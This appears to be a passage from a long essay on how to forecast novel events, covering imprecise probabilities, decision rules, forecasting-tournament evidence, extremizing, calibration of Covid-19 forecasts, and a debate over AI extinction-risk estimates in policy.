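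### Overconfident and striking models

The most common complaint about forecasting from causes is that people trust their models too much. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used heat flow to estimate that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. Even his upper limit was less than a hundredth of the true age, partly because nobody then knew about radioactivity. In 1954 American scientists who knew the theory and had a great deal at stake predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

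These failures justify an allowance for error and suggest that it should often be large, but they don't show where the forecast should go. Kelvin's range needed to be much wider, but an even spread over every conceivable age would have thrown away the information he had. Where a type of model has a track record, a forecaster can measure its overconfidence. If events that such models gave a 1% chance have happened 4% of the time, she should treat a 1% forecast as 4%. Models that give reassuring forecasts need the same correction, as the physicists of the 1930s found.

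Critics also say that the models people hear about are the striking ones. Suppose 100 people model a risk whose true chance is 20%, and their errors are typically about 5 points. The highest estimate will be about 32% on average, and if newspapers report only that one, readers will overestimate the risk even though the modellers as a group did nothing wrong. Many striking forecasts about atomic energy failed. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether radium would light bicycle lamps, and in 1933 a headline announced that science was ready to harness a "vast force". People now retell Szilard's forecast because it came true. Ord (2022), in a study of the atomic bomb's development, advises treating that history as an account of a similar case, not as a guide to what will happen.

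Selection can also favour reassuring estimates. A laboratory that wants to run an experiment has reason to publish the argument that it is safe, and protesters have reason to publish the opposite argument. Ord and colleagues warn of this bias on both sides and suggest using two teams, one to assess the risk objectively and the other to try to show that the danger is real. The teams then take turns criticising each other's work. A reader who sees a striking claim has reason to check how it reached her, but she can't tell how much to discount it unless she has some idea of how many less striking estimates she never saw.

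A causal argument at least shows what to check. Szilard's forecast depended on whether splitting uranium released neutrons, so he could test the most doubtful step cheaply with rented radium, and the result should have changed Fermi's 10% estimate substantially. A bare 50% forecast would have given nobody a reason to run that test. This advantage shrinks when the doubtful steps concern decisions people will make decades from now, because no experiment can test those in advance. The forecast then depends more on the allowance for error, and therefore on the fallback.

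## The case for giving no single probability

When a forecaster has no better reason to fall back on 1% than on 50%, some economists and philosophers think she should decline to give a single number. The economist Frank Knight drew the distinction behind this view in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds, either by reasoning, as with dice, or by counting, as with house fires, and "uncertainty" for cases where nobody has a valid way to group similar cases, as when a manufacturer decides whether to build a bigger factory. Knight thought that manufacturers still estimate their chances, and even how far to trust the estimate. Many people who now speak of "Knightian uncertainty" go further and say that no estimate is legitimate.

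Keynes went further in the same year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he held that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that people can't always say which of two probabilities is larger. He also separated how strongly the evidence favours a conclusion from how much evidence there is, which he called the weight of the evidence. A new piece of evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it adds weight either way.

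In 1937 Keynes wrote that there was "no scientific basis" for calculating probabilities about some matters, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time. He was right that nobody could calculate the chance of war, but a careful observer could at least say that war was likelier than in 1927, because Germany had since rearmed and sent troops into the Rhineland.

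John Kay and Mervyn King revived the argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). One of their examples is the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected house. President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was there at between about 40% and 95%. Kay and King think such figures hid the advisers' uncertainty without helping the president. They want decision makers to ask "what is going on here?" and choose plans that would work in many possible futures.

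### Two coins and a set of probabilities

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a second coin, which may be biased to any degree, has never been tossed. Most people would give each coin a 50% chance of landing heads on its next toss. The philosopher James Joyce says that the evidence is equally balanced in the two cases but has far more weight in the first, an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out.

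The difference shows up when the coins are tossed again. If each lands heads once, Laplace's rule raises the forecast of heads from 50% to 50.5% for the tested coin and from 50% to 67% for the untested one. After ten heads in a row, the forecasts are 54% and 92%. So a forecaster who uses single probabilities can already show how much evidence she has by how much she would revise them. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that this is enough, because a percentage describes the balance between outcomes and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

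This doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the tested coin. Daniel Ellsberg described a similar preference in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of odds fits both choices, because the first suggests that they think red is more likely than blue and the second suggests the opposite.

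Joyce and others therefore represent a person's belief by a set of probabilities. The set works like a committee, in which each member has precise opinions that are compatible with the evidence. For the tested coin, every member says 50%. For the untested coin, the members' opinions cover the whole range from 0% to 100%. In Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red one third, but their figures for blue run from zero to two thirds. A person who avoids bets on which her committee disagrees will make both of the common choices. (She may also just suspect that whoever offers the bet knows what is in the urn, in which case the choices say little about how to represent belief.)

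The set also avoids the cube factory problem. If the committee includes every possible probability distribution, the chance of a side of half a foot or less ranges from 0% to 100%, whether the outsider thinks in lengths, areas or volumes. This fits Norton's argument that no single probability can express total ignorance.

Critics reply that unclear evidence need not make a belief unclear. Carr (2019) argues that a seemingly imprecise belief is a precise one combined with uncertainty about what the evidence supports. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* similarly argues that not knowing how to settle on a number does not show that no number is right. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows which number a forecaster should report.

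### When evidence never narrows the range

A set of probabilities has to respond to evidence, and the widest set cannot. Suppose a forecaster has no idea whether a new virus spreads through the air, so her committee holds every opinion from 0% to 100%. A laboratory then reports a result that is 99 times as likely if the virus is airborne as if it isn't. Bayes's theorem changes a member's opinion from p to

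99p / (99p + 1 − p).

| Opinion before | After one such result | After two |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |

Every opinion strictly between 0% and 100% rises, but the committee's opinions still cover the whole range, because for any figure in between, some member started low enough to end there. If her committee's opinions had initially run only from 1% to 99%, two results would have brought every member to at least 99%.

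The statistician Peter Walley proposed a way to start with an almost fully open range of probabilities and still learn from data. Like Laplace's rule, his model can add two imaginary trials to the record, but the event's share of them can be anything from none to both. Before any data, the probability of the event in the next trial ranges from 0% to 100%. After 200 years without the event, it ranges from 0 to 2/202, or about 1%, with Laplace's answer of 1/202 in the middle.

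Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, proved that the range no longer narrows when observations can be mistaken, however rarely. Suppose the historical records have a one-in-a-million chance of missing the event in any year when it happened. The range then returns to 0% to 100%, and another ten thousand quiet years would not narrow it. The set includes prior distributions that make it almost certain that the event happens every year. One quiet year in a perfect record would rule that out, but an imperfect record could have missed the event 200 years in a row. The chance of that is 1 in 10¹²⁰⁰, but some of these priors put so much weight on a yearly event that 200 misses remain the more likely explanation.

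Almost any observation can be mistaken, so the result covers most real problems. Piatti and colleagues conclude that people should begin with weak beliefs that are still stronger than Walley's. Another proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is to drop committee members who gave the evidence an extremely low probability. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that many sets of probabilities don't have the problem. But a forecaster who leaves out extreme opinions has to decide which ones count as extreme. For an event with no record, that decision largely determines her range, much as the starting guess determines a single forecast.

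### White's coin and Elga's bets

Roger White, who defended the principle of indifference against the cube puzzle, uses a coin example to object to sets of probabilities. A forecaster has no idea whether some claim is true, but her friend knows. He writes whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. He paints over the coin's original design so that she can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it, and it lands with the claim showing.

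Before the toss, she gave heads a 50% chance. Now she knows that the coin shows heads only if the claim is true, so her range for heads becomes her range for the claim, 0% to 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had come up. Philosophers call this widening dilation. White thinks it absurd that she should have to give up a reasonable 50% however the coin lands. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, agrees that the standard account has a problem, because people should not hold a belief if they already know they will abandon it whatever they learn.

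Defenders reply that each committee member behaves sensibly. One who gives the claim 90% should raise heads to 90% on seeing the claim, and lower it to 10% on seeing the denial. Only a member who gives the claim exactly 50% learns nothing about the coin. The committee ends up with the same range either way, but different members hold the high opinions in each case. Dilation also has ordinary counterparts, as when an informant is either always right or always wrong, and she can't say how much to trust him because she doesn't know which. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories. Even so, someone with a single probability never expects free evidence to make her decisions worse, and that guarantee partly fails for someone with a set of probabilities.

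Adam Elga objects that a person who gives a range of probabilities may turn down guaranteed money. Suppose someone is about to offer her two bets, one after the other, on one toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both earns $5 however the coin lands. If her range for heads is 0% to 100%, the expected value of each bet runs from −$10 to $15, so she may refuse both. A person with a single probability p for heads values the bets at 15 − 25p and 25p − 10 dollars. These add up to 5, so at least one is always worth taking.

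Elga concluded that no sensible decision rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and others replied that one kind of rule does forbid it, and Elga conceded the point. Other defenders of sets think that this kind of rule gives odd advice in other cases and that refusing both bets can be permissible. The example shows that judging each decision separately costs money, and a forecaster can avoid the loss by planning both bets together.

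### Deciding without a number

A decision maker often needs only a range of probabilities. If the raid on bin Laden's suspected house was worth ordering at a 40% chance that he was there, the president didn't need to settle whether the chance was 40% or 95%. Similarly, suppose a town's yearly chance of a flood is between 2% and 30%. If a flood would cause $5 million in damage, a $50,000 barrier pays for itself at any chance above 1%, so the town should build it.

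A $1 million barrier is worth building only if the chance is above 20%, and the range doesn't settle whether it is. The town can pay for a better estimate or take a cheap, reversible step. If it has to decide now, it needs a decision rule. For example, if the rule is to guard against the worst case, the town builds the barrier.

Another common rule is to minimise the largest regret, which is the most a choice could cost compared with the best choice for the true chance. Building costs $0.9 million more than not building if the chance is 2%, and not building costs $0.5 million more than building if it is 30%, so under this rule the town doesn't build.

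Under both rules, the town still acts as if it had a single probability. A town that guards against the worst case will pay up to $1.5 million for a barrier, as if it thought the chance was 30%. One that minimises regret will pay up to $0.8 million, as if the chance was 16%, which is both the midpoint of the range and the forecast that Masterton's method gives. No official has to believe either figure, but anyone who watches enough of the town's decisions can work out which one the town is using.

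*Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against precise probabilities, argues that it is usually circular to claim that precise beliefs lead to better decisions, because people judge the decisions by expected value under those same beliefs. This is a good reply to someone who says the town should have used 16%. It doesn't answer the problem raised by Elga's bets, where refusing both is worse than accepting both whichever way the coin lands.

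### Extinction estimates and public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a version of this argument to AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept a probability for extinction by asteroid because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate an impact's energy to its frequency, which lets them extrapolate to giant impacts nobody has seen. No comparable model exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it. In the tournament whose medians they cite, the middle half of AI experts estimated the risk from AI at 0.25% to 12%, after months in which participants tried to persuade one another and few changed their minds.

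They also suspect that the figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push the figures up. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the true risk is one in a million and a 40% chance that it is 1%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.4%, although she thinks the risk is probably far lower. The selection effects are plausible, but the scoring example is not evidence of bias, because 0.4% is also the right figure for her decisions. In a thousand such cases, she should expect the event to happen in about four.

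Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that fit a range of estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". Aryeh Englander, a reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. He also asked whether policies shouldn't help if the risk is high. Another reader of the newsletter, later renamed AI as Normal Technology, added that any choice between priorities reflects a judgement about likelihood.

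These objections are right about the advice. A town that approved only measures that are worthwhile when the chance of a flood is negligible would reject almost every barrier, even if its range for that chance went up to 30%. It would in effect be using the lowest probability in its range, despite claiming to have no estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument that doesn't depend on the size of the risk. They say a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a ban on releasing AI models openly would limit that freedom. Similarly, a jury can acquit a defendant its members think is probably guilty. But this burden of proof is a political principle, and people can reasonably want a lower one where a mistake would be irreversible.

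Leaving out numbers also makes disagreements harder to see. Alexander points out that "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, which would lead people to act differently. Numbers can mislead too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her 15% estimate of AI doom as optimistic, which Narayanan and Kapoor say bewildered experts.

### Ngo's two norms

Some disagreements about unprecedented events come from different conventions for reporting a belief. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two in a 2023 post, *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. Under inside view norms, people report what their model of the world implies, while under Knightian norms they first adjust for flaws in the model that they can't identify. A person who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might put the chance of cooperation at 0% under inside view norms and 10% to 30%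 under Knightian norms.

Ngo prefers Knightian norms for such subjects because the question may be wrong. Someone in 1823 could not have named computer science if asked which science would be moving fastest in 2023. People a century ago might not have considered a future in which all humans are digital if asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years.

In Ngo's example, one person says the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90%, and another objects that nobody can predict the future so well. They then argue about forecasting and never discuss the reasons for the 90%. Ngo recommends saying "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", which listeners can discuss regardless of how much they allow for error. He thinks the size of that allowance often matters little for action, since the best strategy is usually the one that a person's actual models support.

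Ngo estimates the allowance for Knightian uncertainty from the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how many successful predictions its user has made. He prefers to report three numbers, for true, false and Knightian uncertainty. If the model gives a claim 90% and the allowance is 30%, the report is 63% true, 7% false and 30% Knightian uncertainty. Ngo admits that people, himself included, often add the uncertain part to whichever side doesn't bear the burden of proof. If the claim is that a catastrophe will happen, someone who thinks the pessimists have to prove their case reports 63%, and someone who thinks the optimists do reports 93%.

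Those two figures are the ends of a set of probabilities. In the formula for the pull toward ignorance, the forecaster has set the strength w to 0.3 but left the target u open, so her forecast can be anything from (1 − w)p to (1 − w)p + w. With the same w, a model probability p of 10% gives a range of 7% to 37%. She has decided how far to distrust the model but not what to believe if it fails. A reader of Ngo's post suggested naming the circumstances in which the model would break down, so that other people can check whether those circumstances have arisen.

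## How forecasts of novel events have scored in tournaments

In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began funding research on how accurately people could estimate the chances of events such as wars, whose probabilities Keynes had thought nobody could calculate. For four years, five university teams competed to give the best daily probabilities for political and economic events. The questions covered pandemics, missile tests, trade talks and, early on, who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, won every year.

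### The Good Judgment Project's scores

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, call novel events unique because nobody can look up how often they happen. Thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts about over 500 of these events. The project's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. On the Brier scale, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, untrained individuals averaged 0.189, trained teams 0.136 and superforecasters 0.093. Answering 50% every time because each event was unique would have scored worse than the average untrained volunteer.

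The project also ran experiments inside the tournament, described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). It randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. The 60 best forecasters from the first year worked in elite teams in the second. The table gives second-year scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month, halved to fit the scale above. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, even odds on every option would have scored about 0.265 that year, slightly more than 0.25 because some questions had more than two options.

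| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the first week, when forecasters knew least, untrained individuals did only a little better than even odds. Superforecasters' error scores were already half as large. Superforecasters also revised more often, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question compared with about 1.5 for ordinary volunteers. A forecaster who stays at 50% because the event is novel gives up both the early advantage and the gains from revising.

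Most individuals were still overconfident. When they gave an outcome a 100% chance during the first fifth of a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time, and in the last fifth about 90% of the time. Replacing those early 100% forecasts with 70%, a pull toward 50% with a strength of 0.6, would have improved their scores a lot. This is the best evidence in the tournament for a pull toward 50%. But the right strength came from comparing forecasts with outcomes, and it depended on how much time was left until the answer was known. The same volunteers' less extreme forecasts were much better calibrated, so they needed less correction.

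On some questions, a forecast of 50% would have scored much better than the forecasters did. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their figure as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams averaged 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained individuals and far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. But moving every 20% forecast to 50% improves the average score only if the events happen more than 35% of the time, and there is no sign in the teams' overall scores that they did.

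Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, ran a test that resembles a mild pull toward 50%. They rounded more than 750,000 of the project's forecasts to the midpoints of seven equal bands. The lowest band ran from 0% to about 14%, so a 1% forecast became 7%, an eighth of the way to 50%. Rounding made the superforecasters' average Brier score about 10% worse, but the untrained individuals' score only 0.5% worse. The test is imperfect because rounding also moves some forecasts away from 50%, such as from 13% to 7%. Friedman told the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass killings around the world, that precise numbers helped most with very rare events.

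### Comparison classes for one-off events

Good forecasters look for similar events before they accept that an event is unique. *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, from Good Judgment, advises that "uniqueness is a matter of degree". One of its examples is the hunt for the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony. Nobody had hunted Kony before, but governments have hunted many other fugitives.

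*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a 2019 tournament that asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong-un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last such launch had been in 2017. A reader can derive a rough frequency from the second remark but no number from the first.

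Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested whether using comparison classes goes with accuracy. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts with the 580 explanations marked as using comparison classes had an average error score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 when forecasters ticked no box and 0.49 for untrained forecasters. Karvetski and colleagues call this evidence "far from decisive", because people's later reports of how they reasoned are unreliable. They trained a program to recognise comparison classes in the written explanations, and it found more of them in those of top forecasters.

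Neither result proves that using comparison classes made the forecasts more accurate. Forecasters cite a comparison class when a good one is available, and they may do better on those questions anyway. The training was randomly assigned, so its effect is easier to trust, and it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in the four years. But it covered many things besides comparison classes.

Chang and colleagues also give an example of how leaving out the base rate can make a forecast worse. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies judged it highly probable that the country had programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and President George W. Bush treated this as certain. About 13% of the world's countries had such weapons, and about 17% of those in the Middle East. Moving a forecast of 100% halfway to 17% gives 58%, while moving it halfway to 50% gives 75%. Iraq had no such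 weapons, so the first adjustment would have lowered the Brier score from 1 to 0.34, and the second would have lowered it to 0.56. Both would have helped because the original forecast was extreme and wrong.

### Extremizing

The project averaged its volunteers' forecasts and then moved the average away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. This can make sense even though the individuals were overconfident, because an average of many forecasts has different faults from a single forecast.

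Noise is one reason forecasts of unlikely events are too high on average. Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance, and people typically err by eight points in either direction. Half of them say 10%. The other half would say −6%, but they can't go below 0%. The average is 5%, more than twice what the evidence supports. Errors near either end of the scale have more room to go inward than outward, so they pull the average toward the middle.

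The other reason is that each person knows only part of the evidence. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), two experts each see a different toss of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%. Both see heads, so each correctly gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads. Someone who knew about both tosses would say three quarters, which is more extreme than either expert's forecast. Jonathan Baron and colleagues wrote in 2014 that if many forecasters said 60% for different reasons, a person who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60%.

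The project converted each probability to odds, took the geometric mean, and raised the result to a power it estimated from data. It also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. Suppose three people give an event 5%, 10% and 20%. Their odds are 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, with a geometric mean of about 0.113, or a probability of 10.2%. A power of 1.5 lowers the odds to 0.038 and the probability to 3.7%. This improves the expected Brier score if such events happen less than about 7% of the time. Moving the 10.2% halfway to 50% because the event was novel would instead give 30%.

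A power below 1 would have moved the averages toward 50%, but the project's data favoured moving them away from it. The project's full method beat a simple average of the forecasts in a control group by as much as 60%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) contains a proof that, in its model, if some forecasters have more information than others, a small push away from 50% is more likely to improve a combined forecast than to harm it.

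The average of a crowd's forecasts is already too close to 50%, so pulling it further in that direction makes the error larger. This is evidence against a general rule of pulling forecasts of novel events toward 50%, at least when the forecast is an average.

But moving a forecast away from 50% is not always right. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that a combined forecast should move away from the base rate, which can mean moving toward 50%. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. Suppose two experts share a 10% base rate and hold it as firmly as if they had seen the event once in ten cases. Each then examines ten new cases and finds the event in five, so each forecasts 6/20, or 30%. Counting the shared base rate once,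 they have 11 occurrences in 30 cases between them, or about 37%. In the formula for the pull, the move from 30% to 37% has the 10% base rate as its target u and a strength w of minus one third.

If both experts had examined the same ten cases, the right answer would still have been 30%, because the second opinion would have added no information. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information weakens the case for extremizing and can reverse it. In the published version of their paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, their method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set.

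Forecasters of unprecedented events probably share much of their information, because they read the same few reports. If ten people give a new kind of disaster 5% after reading the same paper, their agreement doesn't justify lowering the combined forecast to 1%. And when forecasters disagree on the base rate, it is unclear which direction extremizing should move the forecast. Extremizing therefore works best for ordinary one-off questions with many informed forecasters.

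### Ranges that were too narrow

The early Covid-19 pandemic was much newer than the subjects of most tournament questions. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers, clinicians and one virologist. Everyone estimated four quantities for the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Well-calibrated ranges would contain three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8 and the public's 0.5.

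| Quantity | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range contained it | Public whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

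The four answers are closely related and concern one pandemic, so they are closer to one test than to four. People also gave a best estimate before their range, which tends to make ranges narrower. Still, the pattern is clear, and infectious disease modellers had the same trouble. McAndrew and Reich surveyed them weekly from February 2020 for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. In mid-March, the combined forecast of 18 modellers gave an 80% chance that the United States would report between 10,500 and 81,500 cases by 29 March. It reported 139,061, and 15 of the 18 had given a highest estimate below that. Their range for deaths in all of 2020 was much wider, extending to 1.2 million, and included the eventual 380,000.

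Ranges were also too narrow in less novel situations. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of about 5,000 ranges that experienced professionals gave in their own fields, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer. In all 27 studies, the ranges contained the answer less than 90% of the time. The Covid-19 survey therefore can't show how much of the overconfidence came from novelty.

These results justify wider ranges, but an ignorance prior would not have produced good ones. Spreading probability evenly over every possible number of British deaths, from none to the population of 67 million, gives a middle 75% range of about 8 million to 59 million. The true figure was less than a hundredth of the lower end. Giving equal probability to each doubling of the number of deaths produces a range from about ten to 7 million, which contains the true figure but would have been too wide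 to be of any use to a hospital.

Widening a range also differs from moving probabilities toward 50%. Suppose an expert's best estimate of deaths is 30,000, her 75% range is 15,000 to 60,000, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. She then doubles the width of her range on that scale, to between 7,500 and 120,000. The last column shows the result if she instead moves each probability about 37% of the way to 50%, which gives the same chance of more than 75,000 deaths as the wider range.

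| Event | Original range | Wider range | Uniform pull toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 75,000 deaths | 6% | 22% | 22% |
| More than 1 million deaths | Under 0.001% | 0.2% | 18% |
| Between 25,000 and 35,000 deaths | 22% | 11% | 32% |

Both methods give the actual outcome a higher probability, but only the uniform pull gives a million deaths an 18% chance. The pull also raises the probability that the toll is close to the forecaster's best estimate, even though she has just become less sure of that estimate. A forecaster who learns that her ranges are too narrow should widen them and recalculate the probabilities.

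How much wider forecasts should be depends on how the quantity changes. If cases double every three days and then level off, a projection of the earlier growth is about 25 times too high after two weeks. If cases are level and then start to double every three days, a flat projection is about 25 times too low. Models that continue the current trend therefore err in opposite directions at the two kinds of turning point, and a general rule to expect worse, or to expect better, would improve forecasts at one kind and worsen them at the other. Forecasters of the 2014 Ebola outbreak mostly erred upward, and four of the seven forecasts described as best cases still exceeded the real death toll.

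According to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, three studies directly compared forecasts by people and by models, one on influenza and two on Covid-19. People tended to do better at predicting cases, but in both Covid-19 studies the combined models did better at predicting deaths. A likely reason is that most people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected, so a model can estimate deaths from recent cases. Future cases depend more on how the public and governments react.

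### Surprising protests and an invasion

*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the few direct comparisons between a base rate and other evidence on surprising events. From 2012, the EMBERS system automatically forecast protests in ten Latin American countries, using news, social media, food prices and exchange rates. The team sent the forecasts to IARPA and its contractor MITRE before the events. MITRE's analysts listed the protests that newspapers reported, and people outside the team scored the forecasts against that list.

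To identify surprising protests, Muthiah and colleagues counted those of the previous three months by country, protesting group and event type. Using the same principle as Jaynes, they calculated the highest-entropy distribution that matched those totals. They classed a combination of country, group and type as surprising if its actual count differed from the expected count by more than five standard deviations. The surprising events included the Brazilian protests of June 2013, which began over a rise in bus fares and drew millions of people. EMBERS forecast a larger share of the surprising events than a model that projected the previous three months' rate forward.

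Current evidence beat a base rate there, but the comparison counts only protests that happened, so it leaves out false alarms on surprising events. EMBERS also missed the start of the Brazilian protests and caught only their later growth and spread. About 68% of its alerts in that period came from a component that looks for announcements of planned protests. In December 2014 it missed a huge day of protest in Mexico, perhaps because people had written the date as a hashtag it couldn't read. Muthiah and colleagues doubt that anyone could forecast the beginning of something like the rise of the Islamic State, though models might track its momentum.

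Russia's invasion of Ukraine was also only partly new. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014. In spring 2021 it massed troops near the border and then withdrew many of them without attacking. When the troops returned that winter, US officials warned for weeks of a full-scale invasion, while Ukraine's government and many analysts played down the danger. Russia attacked on 24 February 2022. Some of the officials who correctly predicted the invasion also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

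A forecaster who gave the invasion of Ukraine a 20% chance and the quick fall of Kyiv 90% would have scored better on both questions with 50%. But a forecaster who gave an attack 10% in 2021 and 80% in 2022, and the fall of Kyiv 70%, would have had an average Brier score of 0.18, where lower is better, despite a serious mistake about Kyiv. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25. These forecasts are invented, and one war can't show how often experts are surprised. People remember the invasion partly because it was a surprise, and have mostly forgotten the 2021 build-up.

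### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tournament questions usually close within months. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines experts' forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

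*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* scores experts on how well they separated cases that happened from those that didn't. For nuclear weapons, the score is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that acquired them than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On 25-year forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The easiest forecasts about borders, which looked five years ahead, scored 0.86. Most of the questions may have been easy, and the forecasters may have been unusually good.

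These scores depend only on how a forecaster ranks the cases. Moving every probability halfway to 50% leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores can't directly show whether a pull would have helped. The rarity of such changes suggests that it would not. If 5% of the cases in a set happen, forecasting 50% for each gives a Brier score of 0.25, while forecasting 5% for each gives about 0.05 (lower is better). The study deliberately covers slow changes to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, so forecasters' success in it does not extend to fast-moving subjects such as technology.

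### Which questions get asked

Tournament organisers choose questions that seem uncertain, which makes a 50% forecast look better than it is. Suppose there are 100 conceivable shocks in some year with a 2% chance each, and ten with a 40% chance. Organisers would probably ask only about those ten. A flat 50% scores 0.25 on them, and the best possible forecast scores 0.24. Over all 110, about 5% of the shocks happen, and a flat 5% scores about 0.05, while a flat 50% still scores 0.25. A person who learned from tournaments that 50% is a tolerable answer for novel events would do badly on a list of everything people worry about.

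Other kinds of selection also leave out the most novel cases. A question needs precise wording and a date on which someone can settle it. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that many old forecasts are impossible to score partly because they are vague, and that this problem is often worse for long-range forecasts. Nobody writes questions about events that nobody has imagined. Karvetski and colleagues list the subjects of 399 questions from the 2019 tournament, of which about 70% concerned politics and international relations and 4% concerned technology. Their two examples from technology are a nuclear accident and a deal between Italian telecoms companies, neither of which is a new kind of event. Questions about threats to humanity's survival, like those in the tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger,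 Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), can take decades to resolve.

Tournament studies also rarely separate novel questions from familiar ones. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding made forecasts less accurate on both short and long questions, and on military, economic and health questions, but a question in any of these groups can be routine or new. EMBERS measures surprise using the outcomes, so a forecaster couldn't apply the measure beforehand. A proper test would have several people rate each question's novelty when it opens, then compare the forecasts at each level of novelty with how often the events happened.

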